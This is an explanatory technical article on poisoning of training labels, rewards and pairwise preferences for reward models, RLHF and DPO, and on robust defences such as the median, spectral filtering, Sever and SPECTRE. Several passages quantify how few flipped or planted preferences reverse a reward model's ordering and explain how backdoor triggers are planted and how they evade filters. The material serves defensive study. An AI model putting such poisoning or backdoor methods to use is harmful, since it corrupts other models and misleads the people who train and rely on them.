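# Robust aggregation against poisoned labels, rewards and preferences

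## What counts as a poisoned training signal, and what can a defence promise?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what the trained model does. A spammer who teaches a mail filter that his own messages are harmless is poisoning it, and so is an annotator who takes money to mark the worse of two chatbot answers as the better one. Robust aggregation combines many training signals into one estimate or model so that a corrupted minority cannot decide the result. Statisticians developed the first of these methods to handle measurement errors, and the theory still mostly models data as a cluster of points with some outliers. Human preferences fit that model badly, which affects how useful the classical guarantees are for them.

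### Labels, rewards and preferences

A label is an answer attached to an example, such as "spam" for an email or an activity level for a drug molecule. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Each example contributes a small part of the adjustment through its gradient, and an example with a false label shifts the parameters toward the wrong answer.

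Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions that is usually a neural network, using rewards instead of correct answers. The policy receives a numerical reward when it acts, and training makes actions with a high total reward more likely. An attacker who can write to the reward log can therefore make a bad action look good. Unless the designers cap the reward, the attacker can also make a single entry as large as they like, which someone reversing yes-or-no labels cannot do.

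A pairwise preference carries less information. A person looks at two outputs, A and B, and picks one. To get a training signal out of that, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which each output has a hidden reward R and the chance of preferring A is a logistic function of the difference:

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

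The probability that people choose A over B depends only on the gap R(A) − R(B). If they choose A with probability p, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). A gap of zero means both are equally likely to be chosen, and a 60–40 split in favour of A corresponds to a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, give the usual way of fitting a reward model, a model that scores outputs: choose its parameters θ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. If $w_i$ is the output that the person preferred in pair i and $l_i$ the one he rejected, this means minimizing

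$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(R_\theta(w_i) - R_\theta(l_i)\big)$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores of this reward model then train the policy in a second stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy π on the pairs themselves. With the prompt left out of the notation, its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(l_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l_i)}\right]\right)$$

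Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and the constant β sets how strongly the training keeps the policy near it. The term inside σ is again a reward gap, but the reward of an output is now β times the change in its log-probability. A label flip reverses an existing label or preference without changing the example itself, which swaps $w_i$ and $l_i$ in both losses.

Planted preferences are harder to detect than false spam labels, which a second reader can usually catch by reading the email. Wu and colleagues point out that a strange answer may express a strange taste, so even screening the data by hand cannot reliably identify planted answers. Much preference data also comes from anonymous online workers.

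### What the attacker may change

Every guarantee holds against a stated kind of corruption, and two guarantees with the same ε may assume quite different attackers. The mildest kind is random noise, where each answer has a fixed probability of being wrong, whatever its content. Random noise weakens a signal without reversing it, as long as fewer than half of the answers are wrong. Tired annotators produce only roughly this kind of noise, since they tend to make the same mistakes in the same places.

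A label-flipping attacker chooses which labels to reverse, up to a maximum of K, the flip budget. Wu and colleagues justify this limit by the money an attacker must spend on fake accounts, malware on users' devices or bribes to annotators. Their attacker cannot alter the outputs being compared, because whoever runs the collection typically fixes them beforehand. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the full dataset and the model's architecture to only part of the data.

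Under Huber contamination, the attacker can make up whole examples. The learner's data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εN, where P is the clean distribution, N is any distribution the attacker chooses, and the contamination fraction ε is the share of training examples the attacker controls. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) compare attackers by whether they see the clean examples before acting and whether they can remove examples as well as add them. Huber's attacker can only add examples, and does so without seeing the clean ones. In an intermediate model, the attacker still can't see the clean examples but can also remove some, and so can shift the clean distribution by up to ε in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

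Under strong contamination, the attacker can both remove clean examples and add corrupted ones. In *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024), the learner first chooses a sample size n, and n clean examples are drawn. The attacker then inspects all of them, replaces any fraction ε with arbitrary examples, and gives the resulting dataset to the learner.

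An attacker who can delete data can make the mean impossible to estimate. Diakonikolas and Kane describe distributions in which only one value ever repeats. That value appears with probability ε and equals the mean, so in clean data any repeated value gives the mean exactly. A strong attacker can remove the repeats, and with them all information about the mean. Every guarantee therefore needs some assumption about the clean data, typically that extreme values are rare.

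Byzantine contributors belong to a different setting, in which several parties train one model together and each sends updates computed from its own data. A Byzantine contributor may send arbitrary updates and change them every round. It can do anything it could have done by poisoning its own data, and it can also send updates that no dataset would produce.

These attackers can be only partly ranked by power. Strong contamination includes label flips as a special case, with ε = K/n, and is at least as powerful as Huber's model. But neither label flipping nor Huber contamination contains the other, because a label-flipper cannot add new examples and Huber's attacker cannot change existing ones. The names are also used inconsistently. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) says it assumes Huber contamination, but its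 attacker inspects the dataset first and may rewrite any εN of its N entries, including both outputs and preferences. That is strong contamination, so the paper's result is stronger than the Huber label implies.

### From one bad value to half of them

According to Huber's *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002), Tukey was apparently the first to recognize, in a 1960 paper, how badly some standard procedures react to small departures from their assumptions. People notice gross departures, but Tukey worried about "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", which is roughly what a competent poisoner would try to produce. In 1964 Peter Huber formulated the problem as a mixture model and proposed an estimator between the mean and the median that penalizes small errors by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs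 for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) dates two models of stronger attackers, total variation and strong contamination, to 1965 and 2016 respectively.

The breakdown point, which people still quote, is the smallest share of corrupted data that can drive an estimator arbitrarily far from the truth. Frank Hampel defined it in print in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). Hampel (2005) recalled that he had already introduced it in his thesis, influenced by a 1967 paper by Hodges on the "tolerance of extreme values".

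The scores 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean and median of 6. Replacing the 8 with 800 raises the mean to 164.4 but leaves the median at 6. Replacing the 4 with 800 instead raises the median only to 7. An attacker who controls one of the five scores can set the mean to any number, but needs to control three to do the same to the median. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) shows that the median of n values breaks down when the attacker controls ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ of them, a share that approaches one half as n grows. For the mean, the share is 1/n, which approaches zero.

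*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves that no rule for locating the centre of a set of numbers does better than the median here, provided the rule moves with the data, so that adding 10 to every score adds 10 to the estimate. One of its examples is a sample of six: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, and the same three values with a large number λ added to each. If the three small values are the uncorrupted ones, a rule that tolerates 50% corruption must give an estimate not too far from 1.5. If λ is then subtracted from all six, the sample again contains 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 along with three corrupted values, so the estimate should again be not too far from 1.5. But a rule that moves with the data must now give an estimate exactly λ lower than before, so for large enough λ the two estimates cannot both be near 1.5.

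The same reasoning extends to any rule and any kind of data. Suppose an attacker can turn a clean distribution P₁ into some observed distribution Y, and can turn another clean distribution P₂ into the same Y. A learner who sees Y has no grounds for choosing between P₁ and P₂, and an unlimited supply of data from Y would not give him any. In Huber's model this requires noise distributions N₁ and N₂ with

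$$(1-\epsilon)P_1 + \epsilon N_1 = (1-\epsilon)P_2 + \epsilon N_2$$

and they exist exactly when the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is at most ε/(1 − ε). At ε = ½ that bound reaches 1, the largest value the distance can take, so every pair qualifies. The attacker mixes in as much of P₂ as there is of P₁, and nobody can say which half was there first.

When less than half the data is corrupted, the ambiguity shrinks but does not disappear. Diakonikolas and Kane use the argument to show that nobody can estimate the mean of a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a guaranteed error smaller than order ε, whatever the sample size. In one dimension, the median achieves that order. If the clean data need not be Gaussian and one knows only that their standard deviation is at most σ, the smallest error anyone can guarantee rises to order σ√ε. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, that is an increase from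 a hundredth to a tenth of a standard deviation. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model quite pessimistic because, as long as the corrupted share stays constant, more data never bring the estimate all the way to the truth. That pessimism seems about right for data that someone is actively trying to corrupt.

### A 60–40 preference

Suppose 1,000 people compare A with B, and 600 of them honestly prefer A. The fitted Bradley–Terry gap is 0.41. An attacker who reverses 101 of the answers for A, slightly more than 10% of the total, leaves 499 for A and 501 for B. The fitted gap drops just below zero, so the reward model scores B above A. The median has a breakdown point of one half, but it doesn't help here because the median of a set of yes-or-no answers is the majority answer. Huber reports that Tukey advised running ordinary and robust methods side by side and thinking hard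 when they differ. In this case they don't differ, because the majority and the average switch to B at the same flip.

How much corruption it takes depends heavily on the attacker. The table gives the fitted gap, starting from 0.41, as the corrupted share grows.

| Corrupted share of all answers | Random flips | Added answers, all for B | Chosen flips from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
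| 10% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 15% | 0.28 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| 20% | 0.24 | −0.08 | −0.41 |

Random flips reverse the result only when they affect more than half of the answers. Added answers reverse it once they make up just over a sixth of the final dataset. Strong contamination gives the attacker no advantage over chosen flips in this case, because the only way to change a yes-or-no answer is to flip it. If the honest majority has share p, an attacker using chosen flips must change just over p − ½ of the answers to reverse the result. For a 51–49 question, that is just over 1%.

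A better algorithm would not get around this, because opposite honest majorities can produce identical data. If an attacker controls 10% of 1,000 answers, an observed 500–500 split could have been 600–400 or 400–600 had every answer been honest. With that attacker, only an observed majority above 60% is certain to match the honest majority.

Gaps this small can have large effects on the trained policy. With β = 0.1, a policy that fully minimizes the DPO loss on the clean 60–40 data multiplies its odds of producing A rather than B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, relative to the reference model. After an attacker reverses 12% of the answers, the fitted gap is −0.08 and the same training more than halves those odds. Real training runs stop short of the exact minimum, so these figures are upper limits on the effect.

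An attacker may need to poison far less than 10% of a large dataset, because they need a majority only on the topics they care about. If 500 of 100,000 comparisons concern one topic and split 300–200, flipping 51 from the majority side, about 0.05% of the dataset, reverses the preference on that topic. This calculation is inexact because a real reward model also generalises from other topics, but experiments by Wu and colleagues point to the same conclusion. In their language-model setting, poisoning 0.3% of the data gave nearly complete success.

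None of this formally counts as breakdown. Davies and Gather observe that yes-or-no data allow a breakdown point of 1, twice the supposed maximum. A Bradley–Terry fit with linear rewards is a form of logistic regression, where even a rule that always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, and a fit with a mild penalty on large parameters comes close to that. The breakdown point measures whether corrupted data can drive an estimate to infinity, but an attacker can reverse a preference just by pushing the estimate across zero. Huber, who wrote an influential 1983 paper on breakdown points with Donoho, came to think that insisting uncritically on one near 50% was as foolish as using a method with one below 5%.

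### Four kinds of promise

Because the breakdown point settles so little here, it helps to ask exactly what each defence promises. A rule that ignores its data is immune to poisoning and gives nobody a reason to lie, so any promise also needs evidence of accuracy on clean data.

Most of the statistical theory guarantees bounded estimation error, meaning that the result lies within a stated distance of the truth if the corrupted share is at most ε and the clean data are well behaved. For example, *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound of order σ√ε for a filter that works alongside ordinary training, where σ limits how much the gradients of clean examples vary. The bound does not grow with the number of parameters, but it can still be too large to be useful. An error of up to 0.5 on a reward gap of 0.41, for instance, leaves the sign of the gap uncertain. Giving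 users a trustworthy margin of error is also harder than giving them an estimate, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) remarks that this problem has received considerably less attention.

A poisoning certificate is a proof that a single output cannot change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples. The 600–400 vote has a trivial certificate, because reversing any 99 votes cannot change the winner. Partition-and-vote methods provide similar certificates for neural networks by training many models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote among their outputs. The proof covers only the output's stability, so a wrong output can have as strong a certificate as a correct one.

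For a policy, what matters is the reward it goes on to collect, and distance between parameters is a poor guide to that. The corresponding promise is a bounded loss of reward. Mandal and colleagues state theirs as a suboptimality gap,

$$\text{SubOpt}(\pi, \pi^\star) = V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\pi}$$

where V is the expected total of the true reward, π is the policy that comes out of the corrupted data and π* is the policy one wanted. How fast their bound grows with ε depends on coverage, that is, on how well the collected data represent the actions of the policies one wants to evaluate. With uniform coverage it grows almost in proportion to ε. Under weaker coverage conditions it grows as √ε or as ε^¼, which for small ε is far worse: at ε = 1%, and again ignoring constants, the three rates give about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32.

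Some people mean the model no harm but exaggerate their preferences because they want it to share their taste. The useful promise against them is that the aggregation rule is strategyproof, which means that no participant can gain by misreporting his preferences. Suppose three labellers put the ideal formality of an assistant at 3, 5 and 8 out of 10, and each wants the result as close as possible to his own figure. The mean is 5.33, and the labeller at 8 can raise it to 6 by claiming 10. The median is 5. It stays at 5 if he claims anything from 5 upwards and moves further from 8 if he claims less, so he can't gain by lying. But strategyproofness doesn't limit the influence of someone who controls several accounts. An attacker with two of the three can put the median wherever he likes, even though the rule is still strategyproof.

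## How does spectral filtering find and remove poisoned examples?

A median works well against poisoning when estimating a single number, but training adjusts many numbers at once. A gradient has one entry per model parameter, so averaging the gradients of all training examples means estimating a mean in as many dimensions as the model has parameters. In the simplest version of the problem, an attacker controls a share ε of a cloud of points in d dimensions, and the analyst wants to find the centre of the rest.

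### Medians and distance checks in many dimensions

Suppose the clean points come from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Taking the median of each coordinate keeps the error in each one to order ε, but by Pythagoras' theorem, d errors of size ε add up to a distance of ε√d. At ε = 1%, an attacker who places points far out on the positive side of every coordinate moves each median by about 0.0127. In 10,000 dimensions, that puts the estimate 1.27 units from the true centre. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can also err by order ε√d.

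Tukey's median avoids the factor √d by choosing a point that lies near the median in every direction. But there are infinitely many directions to check, and computing this median is NP-hard in general. According to the textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, for several decades every known algorithm either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew with the dimension.

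Deleting every point that lies unusually far from the centre can miss poisoned points that shift the mean. In 10,000 dimensions, a clean point lies about √10,000 = 100 units from the centre, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. If a planted point resembles a clean one but is displaced by an extra 10 units in one direction, its distance from the centre is about √(10,000 + 100) = 100.5, which is well within the normal spread. If 1% of the points share this displacement, they move the mean by 0.1, and checking distances from the centre does not find them. An attacker can also place the whole 1% at distance 100 in the same direction, which moves the mean by a full unit while keeping every planted point at a normal distance.

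### Why a shifted mean leaves extra variance

Points that move the mean together also increase the variance in the direction they move it. Let v be that direction, and suppose the planted points shift the mean along v by δ. Because they make up only a share ε of the data, they must lie on average δ/ε from the true centre along v. The average of their squared displacements is at least the square of the average, so they add at least

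$$\epsilon \cdot \left(\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\epsilon}$$

to the variance along v. In the example, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, so the planted points add 0.01/0.01 = 1. The clean variance was 1, which means the attack has roughly doubled the variance in one direction while changing the length of each planted point by half a percent. The bolder attack adds 100.

The analyst does not know v in advance but can compute it from the covariance matrix, which describes how the data vary in every direction. The matrix's top eigenvector is the direction in which the data vary most, and standard linear algebra finds it without trying the directions one by one.

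An attacker could avoid creating extra variance in any one direction by placing the planted points in random directions, 100 units from the centre. Such points may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but they do little harm because they mostly cancel each other out. Among a million points, 10,000 of them would shift the mean by only about 0.01. A filter therefore only has to catch outliers that shift the mean in similar directions.

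The argument also works in reverse: if no direction has excess variance, the ordinary mean is close to the truth. Diakonikolas and Kane prove this for clean data that are "stable", which means that after the deletion of any ε share of the points, the mean in every direction stays within some small η of its true value and the variance within η²/ε of 1. Split the corrupted dataset into its surviving clean points, with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and the planted points, with $\mu_p$ and $\Sigma_p$. The covariance of the whole is then

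$$\Sigma = (1-\epsilon)\Sigma_c + \epsilon\Sigma_p + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)(\mu_p-\mu_c)(\mu_p-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

Suppose the largest variance in any direction is 1 + λ. Along the line from $\mu_c$ to $\mu_p$, stability keeps the clean term near 1, and the planted term cannot be negative. The last term can therefore be little more than λ, which limits the distance between the two means to order η/ε + √(λ/ε). The planted points shift the overall mean by ε times that distance, which gives a total error of order η + √(ελ).

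Spectral filtering requires a lot of data because sampling noise also creates variance. For n clean Gaussian points in d dimensions, with true variance 1 in every direction, the largest sample variance over all directions is about (1 + √(d/n))². With 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, this is about 4, so sampling noise hides poisoning that adds 1 to the variance in a single direction. With a million points, it falls to about 1.21, and the same addition stands out.

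### The filter and its error rates

Two groups published the first efficient algorithms with small errors in high dimensions in 2016: Diakonikolas, Kamath and four co-authors in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), and Lai, Rao and Vempala in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016). The work of the first group led to the method that most people now use, the spectral filter, which removes examples with large projections on the direction in which the data vary most. It goes as follows:

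1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would show, output the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise project every point onto v, remove the points that lie too far out (or give them less weight), and return to step 1.

The cutoff distance depends on the assumptions about the clean data. For Gaussian data, the filter can look for a distance beyond which there are more points than expected under a bell curve. It can't avoid removing some clean points. Suppose 1% of a million points are planted, centred 3 units away along v with the same spread as the clean points, and the filter removes everything more than 3 units from the clean centre. It deletes about 5,000 planted points and 2,700 clean ones. The guarantees only require each pass to remove more planted points than clean ones,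 at least on average.

The possible error depends on how much variance an attacker can hide. If the analyst knows only that the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the clean variance along v might be close to zero, and the attacker can then add about σ² without exceeding the limit. Setting the added variance, δ²/ε, equal to σ² gives an error of δ = σ√ε. With Gaussian data of known variance 1, the attacker can hide much less, only about ε log(1/ε), because deleting the most extreme ε share of the points changes the variance by that order. Setting δ²/ε equal to this amount gives δ = ε√log(1/ε).

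The table lists the rates that Diakonikolas and Kane give for efficient algorithms, next to the smallest error that any algorithm could guarantee. The numbers leave out constants, and the last column also leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Clean data | Error of efficient algorithms | Smallest possible error | Error at ε = 1% | Examples needed at ε = 1%, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | σ√ε | 0.1σ | 1 million |
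| Variance 1, bounded fourth moments | ε^¾ | ε^¾ | 0.03 | 10 million |
| Variance 1, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | 100 million |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | ε√log(1/ε) | ε | 0.02 | 100 million |

The errors don't grow with d, but the amount of data needed does. The bounds of Lai, Rao and Vempala are within a factor of √log d of the best possible, and that factor is about 3 in 10,000 dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane prove these rates with another method, which uses convex programming to assign weights to the points. This method needs only the stability condition, but it relies on the ellipsoid algorithm and is quite slow, so in practice people use the filter.

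The 2016 filtering algorithm had to be revised before it worked on real data. According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases because many of its steps were too conservative. The revised filter handles hundreds of dimensions and needs weaker assumptions about the clean data.

### Sever

Sever, the 2019 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues, applies the filter to gradients instead of data points. This suits model training better, since an odd-looking example does no harm if its gradient is ordinary. To shift the fitted parameters, planted examples need gradients that are large and point in a common direction. Write $f_i(w)$ for the loss of example i at parameters w. Sever then repeats these steps on a set S, which at the start contains all n examples:

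1. Fit the model to S with any standard training method and call the result w.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla f_i(w)$ of every example in S and subtract the average gradient $\hat\nabla$. The centred gradients form the rows of a matrix G.
3. Compute the top right singular vector v of G, which is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((\nabla f_i(w) - \hat\nabla)\cdot v\big)^2$.
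5. Remove high-scoring examples from S and refit. Stop when a pass removes nothing.

In linear regression with squared loss, the gradient of an example is its input times its prediction error, $x_i(w \cdot x_i - y_i)$. These gradients sum to zero at the fitted w, so the planted examples' total gradient exactly cancels the clean examples' total. If 1% of the examples are planted and they keep w away from the value that the clean examples alone would give, their average gradient must be 99 times as large as the clean average. The planted examples then tend to have far higher scores, even if their inputs and labels look normal.

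The version that Diakonikolas and colleagues analyse removes examples at random. It draws a threshold uniformly between zero and the highest score, then deletes every example that scores at or above it. An example with half the highest score has a 50% chance of removal. The expected number of deletions in any group is proportional to the group's total score, so a pass removes more planted examples than clean ones, on average, whenever the planted examples have the larger total.

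The published stopping rule appears to contain an error. The pseudocode ends the filtering when $\sum_i \tau_i \le c\,\sigma$ for some constant c > 1, where σ² bounds the variance of the clean gradients. The version of May 2019 prints this condition, and so does the first version, from March 2018. But a score is a squared gradient, which one can sensibly compare only with σ², and the sum grows with the size of the dataset while the limit stays fixed. The proof in the appendix works with the average score. It also prints σ where it needs σ², since a later step holds only if the average is at least 12σ². The condition that fits the proof is

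$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \tau_i \;\le\; 12\,\sigma^2$$

With 4,000 clean examples, σ = 1 and a gradient variance of 1 along v, the scores sum to about 4,000. If c is 12, an implementation that follows the printed pseudocode would keep deleting clean data until almost none remained.

### What Sever guarantees

The main result, Theorem 2.1, concerns approximate critical points. A point w is a γ-approximate critical point of a loss if no direction that stays within the allowed parameters lowers the loss at a rate above γ. Let $\bar f$ be the expected loss on clean data and H a closed set of allowed parameters. The theorem assumes that:

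- the training method in step 1 always returns a γ-approximate critical point of the average loss on the data it receives;
- the losses $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and $\bar f$ each have a lower bound on H;
- at least (1 − ε)n of the examples form a good set, whose gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every w in H;
- the average gradient of the good set lies within σ√ε of $\nabla \bar f(w)$, again at every w in H.

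Under strong contamination, Sever then returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of $\bar f$ with probability at least 9/10. Sever takes σ as an input, so the user must know or guess it.

The proof bounds the number of bad examples still in S plus the good ones already deleted. This total starts at no more than εn and does not grow on average, so with probability 9/10 it never exceeds 10εn. In that case, Sever discards at most 11εn examples. But one step of the proof requires two thirds of the dataset to remain, which limits the argument as written to an ε of at most about 3%. The appendix states the follow-up result only for ε below an unspecified constant.

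A critical point can still be a poor model. If the loss is not convex, as with neural networks, the theorem shows only that the true loss is nearly flat at the returned parameters, and they may be far from the best ones. Corollary 2.3 gives more for convex losses. It keeps the two conditions on the good set and adds that H is convex and that no point of H lies further than r from the origin. With $w^*$ for the best parameters in H, and again with probability at least 9/10,

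$$\bar f(w) - \bar f(w^*) = O\big((\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon} + \gamma)\,r\big) \quad \text{if } \bar f \text{ is convex,}$$

$$\bar f(w) - \bar f(w^*) = O\left(\frac{\epsilon\sigma^2 + \gamma^2}{\xi}\right) \quad \text{if } \bar f \text{ is } \xi\text{-strongly convex.}$$

Strong convexity means the loss curves upward by at least ξ in every direction. If training is exact (γ = 0) and σ, r and ξ all equal 1, an ε of 1% gives bounds of order 0.1 and 0.01.

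The bounds can be weaker for particular models. For logistic regression, which includes a Bradley–Terry fit with linear rewards, the bound on excess loss is of order ε^¼ up to logarithmic factors, assuming that the inputs have bounded second moments and that few of them lie near any one hyperplane. At ε = 1%, this bound is about 0.32, ignoring constants. That is a weak guarantee, since a model that gives every answer a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.69.

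### Spam and drug data

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler algorithm than the one in the theorem. They removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each round and stopped after a set number of rounds. They set that share from the true ε, which a real defender would have to guess. They also tuned the regularization, the penalty on large parameters, on uncorrupted data. Their attackers could only add examples, as in Huber's model.

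The Sever paper compares its method with six baselines. One removes nothing. Four remove the examples with the highest scores, each using a different score: the input's distance from the mean, the loss, the length of the gradient, or the length of the centred gradient. The sixth, RANSAC, fits many random subsets and keeps the fit with the lowest test error, a criterion chosen to give RANSAC every advantage. The centred-gradient baseline is the closest to Sever and differs only in using the gradient's full length instead of its projection on v, so the comparison between them is a direct test of the variance argument.

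The spam experiment used a support vector machine, a linear classifier, trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus with 5,116 features each. The attacks were generated with a poisoning algorithm by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. With 1% corruption, about 41 planted emails, Sever misclassified 7.34% of the 1,035 test emails under the worst attack. The baselines misclassified between 13.43% and 20.48%, and a model trained on uncorrupted data misclassified 3%.

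At 3% corruption, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks, but in the other six the filter missed some of the outliers. A support vector machine's loss and gradient are both zero for examples that it classifies correctly by a clear margin. Some planted emails were classified correctly at first and got a high score only after the filter had removed others and refitted the model. A third round of filtering reduced the error for all six attacks to 7.4% or less. That round was added after the failures were seen, so a defender who had fixed the number of rounds in advance might not have run it.

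The drug experiment used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, to predict the activity of compounds from the ChEMBL database. It had 3,084 training examples and 1,000 test examples, each with 410 features. The planted data pulled the model towards predicting zero for everything. At 10% corruption, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, only slightly better than the best baseline's 1.51. The worst baseline had an error of 2.33, and the error without corruption was 1.23. Most of the baselines did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly deleted good examples, which gave the planted ones more influence.

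Sever outperformed the baselines on this dataset only above about 5.5% corruption. With very little corruption, all the methods did better than the model trained on the original data, apparently because that data already contained a few natural outliers. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned their main attack to defeat the baselines, but Sever's error also stayed relatively small when they tuned the attack against Sever. Later attackers had more success against such filters.

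These results provide little evidence about whether the theorems hold in practice, since the experiments fall well outside their conditions. For linear regression, the theory requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples. With d = 410 features and ε = 10% corruption, that is more than 10¹⁵, but the experiment used about three thousand. The filter evidently works with much less data than the proofs require, at least against these attacks.

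### Filtering at every gradient step

One can also filter during training instead of after it. Prasad and three co-authors developed this approach independently in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), and the appendix to Sever describes a similar algorithm. At each step of gradient descent, the algorithm estimates the mean of all the examples' gradients with a robust method such as the spectral filter, then uses the estimate to update the parameters. Even if every estimate has an error of order σ√ε, the algorithm reaches an O(σ√ε)-approximate critical point, the same rate as Sever's.

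Filtering afresh at each step requires somewhat weaker assumptions than Sever, which needs a single good set of examples whose gradients behave well at every w. With filtering at each step, the good set can differ between values of w. This could matter if, for example, a clean but unusual example has an extreme gradient at some parameters and an ordinary one at others.

Estimating the gradient robustly at every step is slow because each estimate has to process the whole dataset, while stochastic gradient descent uses only a few examples per step. The algorithm also does not keep a record of which examples it rejected, so it has to find the same outliers again at the next step. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that Sever often needed only a constant number of complete training runs. Because Sever treats training as a black box, they could also use optimized software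 for each kind of model. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that robust gradient estimates are enough for robust regression but do not necessarily give the smallest possible error.

### Hidden activations and backdoors

Neither method scales easily to large neural networks. With a million training examples and a billion parameters, the matrix of gradients would have 10¹⁵ entries. A network's hidden activations, the numbers that an inner layer computes from each input, often have only hundreds or thousands of entries per example. They are also a good place to look for a backdoor, behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For instance, a small mark in the corner of a photograph might make a network classify any animal as a cat. Accuracy on ordinary test data does not reveal the backdoor, because the network behaves normally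 without the trigger.

Tran, Li and Madry applied the variance argument to activations in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The trigger may change only a few pixels, but it predicts the planted label so well that training tends to strengthen the activations that respond to it. The hidden-layer activations of the poisoned examples then shift in a shared direction, even though the change is hard to see in the images. The defender trains a network on the full dataset and groups the examples by label. Within each group, the defender centres the activations, computes their top singular vector and scores every example by its squared projection onto it, as in Sever. The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network on the rest.

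Grouping by label concentrates the poison. If an attacker adds 500 images with the same false label to a dataset of 50,000 images in ten equal classes, those images make up about 1% of the dataset but 9% of their class. In experiments by Tran, Li and Madry, the filter often removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the misclassification rate on images with the trigger came within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

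These results depend on the poisoned activations being separate from the clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where there was little separation, the same filter found no poisoned images in most tests, even though the defender knew which class to check.

Natural variation can also hide a backdoor. Suppose the clean activations in a class have variance 25 in one direction, perhaps because the animals appear in different poses, and variance 1 in all others. If 5% of the examples are poisoned and displaced by 4 units in one of those other directions, the variance there rises from 1 to only about 1.76. The top singular vector still points along the direction with variance 25, so the filter removes unusual but clean pictures.

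SPECTRE, a 2021 method by Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh, addresses this by robustly estimating the covariance of the clean activations. It then rescales the activations so that the clean ones have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance in the pose direction falls from 25 to 1, and the poisoned direction now has the largest variance, at 1.76.

Other researchers got mixed results with SPECTRE. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against an attack on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets used in place of a large training set. SPECTRE detected the poison in some cases, including one with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. But it could not separate poisoned from clean examples in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and the paper concludes that SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against this attack.

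*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that SPECTRE identifies poisoned images effectively but fails when there are too many of them. This is probably because the robust covariance estimate depends on the poison being a small minority. Once the poisoned share of a class is large enough, the estimate includes some of the variance from the poison, and rescaling shrinks the direction the filter uses to detect it. The paper's method therefore first removes some of the poisoned images with a separate check on the network's predictions. SPECTRE then finds more of the remaining ones.

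Estimating a covariance matrix is harder than estimating a mean, since the matrix has about d²/2 separate entries and the mean has only d. Researchers are still looking for methods that need less computation. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025), as its title suggests, proposes a fast method with limited robustness.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral filtering to models trained on computer code. Every attack configuration in the paper succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. According to the paper, existing attacks could also lead developers to prefer the model trained on poisoned data over the clean one.

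## Where do outlier filters fail?

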